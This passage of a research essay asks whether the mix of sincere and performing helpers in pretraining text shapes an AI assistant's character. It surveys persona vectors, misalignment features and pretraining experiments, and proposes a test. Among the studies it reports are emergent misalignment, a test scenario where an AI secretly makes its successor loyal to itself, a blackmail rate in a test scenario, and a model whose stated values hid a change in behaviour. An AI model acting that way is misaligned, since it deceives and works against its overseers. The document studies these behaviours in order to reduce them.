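If known sincere replies average +0.3, known performing ones −0.2 and the whole forum +0.1, the sincere share is (0.1 + 0.2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. But individual scores vary a lot. If human replies were as hard to separate as Amram's single answers, the margin of error would be about 33 percentage points with 100 known replies of each kind and about 10 with 1,000 of each. These margins assume that the known replies are typical of the rest.

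The Diplomacy messages described earlier could provide a first test on human authors, because the senders marked their own lies. In one example from *Should I Trust You?*, Austria offers to support another player's move into Kiel and then doesn't. The paper also has a category for feigned trust and loyalty, which is closer to performing help than a false excuse is, but the paper assigns categories by keywords such as "friend". The test should compare each player's lies with the same player's honest messages, so that the score doesn't just reflect who writes more warmly. Most players would have ten or fewer lies, so the test would have to pool results across players.

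Several checks from Amram's study would be useful here. One is to score the texts under unrelated headers, which should not separate the groups. Amram found that headers about animals distinguished hostile from normal answers at close to chance level, so the signal in that study depended on what the headers described. Another check is to reword the headers and repeat the test. Researchers should also correct for length, because the score adds up over tokens and a seller's article may be much longer than a volunteer's reply.

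Memorisation is a further problem, but only for human text. A base model may have memorised a page from its training corpus, particularly if the corpus contains many copies, and it would then assign high probability to the next words after any header. Scores for such pages would shrink towards zero whatever the author's motive. Researchers could avoid this by using a base model that was not trained on those pages.

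### Directions for traits in base models

Activations offer another way to look for motive. Persona vectors are directions like the Assistant axis, but for single traits such as evil. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracts one from a base model as follows:

1. Describe the character Alex, mentioned earlier, once with the trait and once with its opposite.
2. Add the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and have the model continue each version.
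3. Keep the continuations that are coherent and show the intended trait.
4. Average the activations over the generated words in each group, then subtract one average from the other.

If activations had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 1) from an average of (3, 1) would give the vector (2, 0), so only the first number would track the trait. Real activations have thousands of numbers. The researchers tested each vector by steering the model with it. On the final base model, the vector for evil raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 on a 100-point scale.

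They repeated the extraction on versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at 17 points in its pretraining. Useful vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, and may exist earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The rest of the corpus could therefore still have considerably changed what the model associated with each trait.

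The study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, but not sincerity. Sycophancy, which the paper defines as telling people what they want to hear, is the closest, but it is a poor substitute. A reviewer who earns affiliate commissions can criticise bad cables to sell good ones, and a friend who sincerely cares about someone can still flatter them.

To build a sincerity vector, researchers would need two versions of a character, Alex, who do the same thing for different reasons. One might fix neighbours' laptops because he hates to see them stuck, and the other because he wants good reviews. Researchers would keep only pairs of continuations in which the help is equally good, because otherwise the vector might track competence. They could then measure how closely the activations for a real passage align with the vector. A strong vector would show that the model distinguishes the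 two kinds of helper, but not how common each kind was in training, since a model might learn to recognise confidence tricksters from a few thousand stories.

Some evidence suggests that models separate behaviours that look alike. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) used simple mathematics problems and found distinct directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. This is the nearest published result to a split between sincere and performing characters. But the model was post-trained, and in mathematics the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the user is right, whereas a sincere character and a performing one who both give correct advice about a cable differ only in motive.

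Surface wording can also distort such measurements. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a classifier that separated honest from dishonest activations almost perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.52–0.59 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Prompt format matters too. In the pretraining study, evil vectors derived from character descriptions, dialogues and stories all steered the model, but their cosine similarities to one another were below 0.5. A sincerity vector derived from descriptions of Alex might therefore work poorly on forum threads, so researchers should build one from each format and check whether they rank the same passages similarly.

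### Texts that activate an assistant's helpful features

Another approach starts with what the model has learned and looks for texts that match it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining documents. The autoencoder describes the activation at each token as a combination of 64 directions, called features, from a set of 2.1 million. To interpret a feature, the researchers read the texts that activated it most.

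They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, which made it broadly malicious, and looked for features that had become more active. The strongest was the feature mentioned earlier that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features that had become less active. The table lists the ten that did most to restore good behaviour when the researchers increased their activity again.

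| Feature | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| Explanatory content | Instructions and explanations, often for consumers |
| Supportive peer advice | Sympathetic personal stories with tips and encouragement |
| Answers in Q&A (two features) | The start of an answer in question-and-answer text |
| Directive advice | Strategic recommendations |
| Planning advice | Risk assessments and recommendations based on evidence |
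| Lifestyle advice | Personal views on learning and self-improvement |
| Sad news | Notices full of grief, and deep remorse |
| Quotes in announcements | Quoted text in news and official statements |
| Formal documentation | Legal, financial and regulatory language |

Supportive peer advice most closely matches the volunteer in the laptop example. Quotes in announcements and formal documentation mostly come from organisations. The explanatory feature could come from either kind of writer. A neighbour's guide to fixing a laptop and an affiliate's guide to buying one could both activate it, since its description covers the kind of text and not the writer's reasons. This feature also had the largest effect. Turning it up brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model OpenAI tested, and it is more active than any other feature on the marker that opens an assistant's reply.

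This connects the assistant's character to particular web formats. Filters such as DCLM-fasttext, which favour question-and-answer text, probably increase the share of text that activates several of these features. That could strengthen the helpful assistant without making its sources more sincere.

Neither study found a feature for the polite, competent helper who wants only a sale. This is weak evidence that no such feature exists, because the researchers were looking for features that control malice after training on bad advice and could easily have missed one for a salesperson who gives good advice. Researchers could look for it directly with Wang and colleagues' method, by comparing the features that are active on matched texts by sincere and performing helpers.

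### Ranking a corpus by activation

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show how to search a corpus for documents that activate such features. They took one million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ran them through four open models. For each of 23 features that could make a model misaligned, they ranked the documents by the feature's average activation across all tokens. The top 1,000 often involved villains, domination or manipulation, and many were blogs, opinion posts or fan pages about fictional characters.

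To check the rankings, they fine-tuned each model on a feature's top 1,000 documents. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, so the method does find relevant text. But it also wrongly ranked certain adult advertisements highly because of their urgent calls to action. With a feature for sincere help, the method could make the same kind of mistake with any seller who writes "I've been there too".

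The ranking also doesn't yet give the share of helpers who are sincere. Average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 and the top 30,000 documents, but the ranking doesn't show where sincere helpers would end and performing ones begin. To set that boundary, researchers would need passages with known motives. They would also have to reweight the results to match a real corpus, because the documents are spread equally over topics. Vetter and colleagues add that the training text of their four models is secret, and that a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it.

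Their last experiment suggests that a text's style affects what a model learns from it. The researchers lightly tidied human-written documents about villains and domination and paired them with questions. After fine-tuning on these, at most 4.6% of a model's replies were misaligned, and about a third of that model's replies were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini used the same documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the share of misaligned replies reached 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent. The researchers can't yet tell whether the format or GPT-4o-mini's phrasing made the difference. Either explanation would fit the earlier evidence that characters who sound like an assistant have more influence.

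Newer tools may make activations easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes models trained to translate activations into sentences, which sometimes mention traits that the text only implies, such as a user's occupation. Researchers could run such a tool on activations from the volunteer's and the trickster's first messages to see whether the sentences ever mention why the writer is helping.

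## Training small models to test whether the mix matters

Measuring the share of sincere helpers in pretraining text is useful only if it helps predict how a model trained on that text will behave. The direct test is to train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ only in their mix of helpers, give them the same post-training, and compare their behaviour before and after post-training. If a model trained on text where 80% of the helpers are sincere treats users no better than one trained on text where 40% are, developers have little reason to measure the share. No one appears to have published this experiment, but several groups have trained models on corpora that differ in related ways.

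### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues' single-register models all had 1.71 billion parameters and the same settings. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, with text repeated for registers that had fewer. The table gives average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
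| How-to | 44.7% |
| Opinion, such as reviews and opinion blogs | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion, such as advertisements | 39.3% |

The model trained on promotional text gained less than 6 points of accuracy between 2 billion tokens and the end of training, about half as much as the model trained on everything. The highest accuracy, 47.5%, came from a blend of how-to, description and opinion. Adding discussion to a similar blend lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 46.4%. A developer who chose data by these scores would cut advertisements, but also the forum threads where volunteers help strangers.

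None of the benchmarks tests whether a model acts in a user's interests. Scores on the closest one, which tests reasoning about social situations, rose by at most 3 points during training for any register. Differences in capability would also complicate a test of care on these models. The model trained on advertisements might give careless advice because it is less capable than the others, rather than because it imitates indifferent sellers.

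### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

*Alignment Pretraining* did test behaviour, but it varied text about AI systems rather than human helpers. The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the corpus. The last two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of tokens, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose badly in one set and well in the other.

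The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

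| Training text | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-back scenarios | After post-training, covered scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples lowered the base model's rate by 36 points, compared with 14 for removing text about AI. The researchers point out that the filtered model's training text contained almost no AIs in high-stakes situations, whereas the added documents often showed an AI considering a bad option and rejecting it. After post-training, the model with good examples still did better than the ordinary one by 22 to 29 points, depending on the prompt.

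If the same holds for human helpers, two corpora with equal sincere shares could produce different models. In a corpus with 60 sincere helpers and 40 performing ones, removing 20 performers raises the sincere share to 75%, and so does adding 60 sincere helpers, but the second change may affect the model much more.

The third row of the table shows that, surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. But when they added such documents only near the end of base training, the rate after post-training was about 42%, worse than the ordinary model's 34%. More performers in a corpus could therefore help or harm, depending on when a model encounters them and perhaps on how clearly the text shows that they are performing.

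These results may exaggerate the effect on character because the added documents closely resemble the test and the researchers could afford only one training run per version. On personality questionnaires, the versions differed little in broad traits such as agreeableness, but the base model with good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for gain. Of the traits tested, this is the closest to performing help. Post-training removed most of that difference.

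### One character throughout the corpus

The first-person reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted into documents all came from one consistent character, whose values followed a written constitution of 35 articles. A special marker introduced each reflection, and the same marker later opened the assistant's replies in post-training. The researchers trained five versions at each of two sizes:

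- ordinary pretraining
- ordinary pretraining without learning from harmful documents
- reflections throughout pretraining
- reflections only near the end
- reflections throughout, then again near the end

The researchers kept the documents in the same order until the final stage, and prevented the models from using a reflection to predict the text after it. Each model therefore learned much the same thing from the original documents, with or without reflections.

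The 3-billion-parameter model trained with reflections throughout pretraining chose the action that fitted the constitution in 66.7% of test questions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary version. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the ordinary version ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding reflections only near the end of pretraining barely changed either result.

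Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. The two scores on the constitution test were 52.1% and 49.3% before post-training, a gap that could be due to chance. On risky choices in moral dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 points before post-training to 18.2 after. Researchers who sampled helpers only from the base models could have concluded that the reflections had almost no effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the largest gap came before post-training, so a test of the mix needs to compare the models both before and after it.

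The researchers also traced particular values from pretraining to the finished assistant by removing every post-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The model with reflections throughout pretraining still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did.

The voice of the reflections mattered too. In the smaller models, third-person reflections left the constitution score close to that of ordinary pretraining. If this holds generally, a nurse's own account of why she stayed late would influence the assistant more than a narrator's account of the same evening. But the stories in *Story Imprinting* passed on the habits of human characters, so fictional helpers should still get some weight.

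### Why a raw count may predict little

Very small amounts of text can have large effects. In one version of *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, about 0.1% of all the training text, at the very end of base training. This cut the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 1%. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs substantially reduced misbehaviour in a Claude model. A larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution cut the model's blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

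Adding 14 million tokens to a 200-billion-token corpus would increase its size by 0.007%, so a share weighted by tokens would hardly change. But these experiments don't show that the rest of the corpus is unimportant. The models in each comparison shared nearly all of it, so comparing them couldn't reveal its effect.

A document also needs more than a mention of AI to be relevant. *Alignment Pretraining* tested 5,219 public-domain stories, about 880 million tokens, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. They worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the text was plot, or because a model of this size couldn't generalise from everyday kindness to serious dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction in a more capable model.

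A better predictor might weight each helper by relevance to the assistant's role:

weighted sincere share = sum of the weights of sincere helpers ÷ sum of the weights of all classified helpers

Suppose a corpus has 990 ordinary helpers, of whom 594 are sincere, and 10 helpers who sound like an assistant, of whom one is sincere. The unweighted share of sincere helpers is 59.5%. If each assistant-like helper influences the model five times as much as an ordinary one, the weighted share is 58%. If each has a hundred times as much influence, it is 35%. Without knowing the weights, a team can't tell whether this corpus is mostly a good or a bad influence. Researchers could estimate the weights by adding equal amounts of text about helpers in different roles to the training data and comparing the effects on the finished models.

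### The same action for different reasons

The pretraining studies above changed both what characters did and why. Some experiments with later training come closer to isolating motive. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation to behave unethically, and misbehaviour on similar tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant resisted the temptation and also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The replies with reasons may have been better in other ways too, but *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that teaching the reason for a behaviour can make it generalise better than examples alone.

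The insecure-code experiments described at the start are a weaker precedent than they first seemed. In the harmless version, the user asks for insecure code for a class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on this version did sometimes express broad malice if the system prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity. The innocent motive may have made the malice depend on a cue instead of preventing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) repeated the comparison over several training runs. The misalignment rate was between 4.5% and 8.0% with the educational motive and between 1.8% and 5.3% without it. The uncertainties are wide, but the rate was higher with the motive that was expected to lower it.

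In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the missing one. They invented a world in which dispatchers choose ships for trading runs. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who either followed an egalitarian charter or maximised profit. They then taught it the task by fine-tuning it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

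In test cases where the motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92% of the time. The models are like two assistants who give identical answers for different reasons, and the earlier documents determined which reason each model acted on.

Replacing just 2% of the examples (164) with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut charter-following from 90% to 13% in the charter-trained model, and profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in the other. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

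Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues, however, report that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Claude's rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, whereas the dispatch rewards were consistent with either motive.

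The contrast between profit and a charter also differs from the one between performing and caring, since a dispatcher could follow the charter without caring about anyone. The documents stated each motive far more openly than most web pages do.

### An experiment that changes only the motive

A test of whether the sincere share matters could begin with pairs of passages that have the same topic, format, advice and outcome, and differ only in one line about the helper's motive. For example, a forum member tells a stranger to try another cable, returns the next day, and later tells a friend why. In one version the explanation is "I kept thinking about her essay, so I went back to check." In the other it is "I kept thinking about my ranking, so I went back to check."

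The experiment would then have five steps:

1. Write many such pairs across topics and formats, with equal length and quality. Confirm that readers can't tell the versions apart when the revealing line is missing.
2. Build five corpora in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the inserted passages reveal care, and the rest reveal another motive. Keep the total number of passages the same.
3. Train identical models on these corpora, with the documents in the same order, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
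4. Give every model the same post-training, using only replies that a sincere and a performing helper would both give.
5. Test the models before and after post-training.

Confidence tricksters should have a separate set of corpora. Their victims lose money, so a model trained on those passages might learn that harm is normal, and the result would be weak evidence about a helper who gives sound advice for the sake of a ranking. A further control could replace the motive with a neutral line such as "I had some time, so I went back to check." This would show whether sincere passages improve a model, performing ones make it worse, or both. Repeating the experiment with an AI or a professional adviser in place of the forum member would help estimate the relevance weights.

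The sincere share of all helpful text would vary less than the sincere share of the inserted passages. Suppose a corpus contains 50 billion tokens of helpful text, 60% of it sincere, and the team inserts another 5 billion. Making all of the inserted text sincere, rather than none of it, raises the overall share only from 55% to 64%. To test a wider range, the team would have to rewrite or remove much of the existing helpful text, which makes it harder to keep everything else equal.

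The test scenarios need to be ones in which a helper who cares and a helper who only seems to care would act differently:

- A user is delighted with a business plan that has a serious flaw, and hasn't asked for criticism.
- The best advice is to use a competitor's free service.
- A user can't tell a careful answer from a careless one.
- The prompt states that no one will rate the reply.

The last condition works best combined with the others. If a model gives the careful answer 90% of the time when it expects a rating and 60% when it doesn't, approval seems to explain part of its effort. A drop from 90% to 88% would suggest otherwise. Researchers could also gradually increase the sacrifice that caring requires, as Baines and colleagues did by making the charter's choice more expensive. Their charter-trained model kept to the charter as the price rose, but after the 2% of conflicting examples,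 its adherence fell sharply.

The test scenarios shouldn't resemble the inserted passages. If the training text is about laptops and forum rankings, a test about business plans gives better evidence that the model learned something general about helping. The team should also state its prediction in advance, including how much behaviour should change for each 10-point rise in the share. If behaviour changed clearly with the share in base models but not in assistants, that would mean post-training had removed the effect. If it changed only when the helpers were AIs or advisers, counting all helpers would be the wrong measurement.

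### How far small models can be trusted

Small models make this experiment affordable. Minder and colleagues needed about 790 GPU-hours to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. Testing five mixes with three seeds each would require 15 runs, or about 12,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 95,000 at the larger. *Alignment Pretraining* assumes a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 15 larger runs would cost about $165,000, excluding the cost of writing the passages and testing the models.

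The smaller set might show no effect even if the mix matters, so only a clear effect would be informative. Minder and colleagues' reflections improved the smaller model by only 2.2 points on risky choices, far less than they improved the larger one. Baines and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model didn't respond to midtraining at any dose they tried. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) notes that very small trial runs for choosing mathematics and code data also tend to mislead, because the models have trained too little.

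Some evidence suggests that results can carry over between model sizes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how far it spread to another. For a given pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, the relationship between unsafe advice in the first and in the second followed nearly the same line across model families and sizes. This suggests that small models may be a fair guide to where else a trait will appear once a model has picked it up. The paper doesn't show that small models pick up traits from pretraining text as readily as large ones do.

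Chance differences between runs also make mixes hard to compare. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Comparing two models at a single point could therefore show a difference unrelated to their corpora. If scores had a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, three runs per mix would leave a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between any two mixes. Measuring persona vectors at each saved point could help separate a steady trend from such jumps. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* leaves open which pretraining data shape those vectors.

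Small models also answer multiple-choice questions badly. Minder and colleagues' models picked the first option about 95% of the time, so the researchers asked each four-option question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and combined the probabilities. Without that step, a test of care would mostly have measured the models' preference for the first option.

A team could save most of the compute by training one base model and adding the different passages only near the end. The evidence conflicts on whether this would give the same answer as varying the passages throughout training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about good AIs at the very end gave a misalignment rate of 15% after post-training, close to the 13% from adding them throughout. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late did little for models' values, though they were enough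 to make models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. Helpful characters appear throughout a real corpus, so at least some runs would need to start from the beginning.
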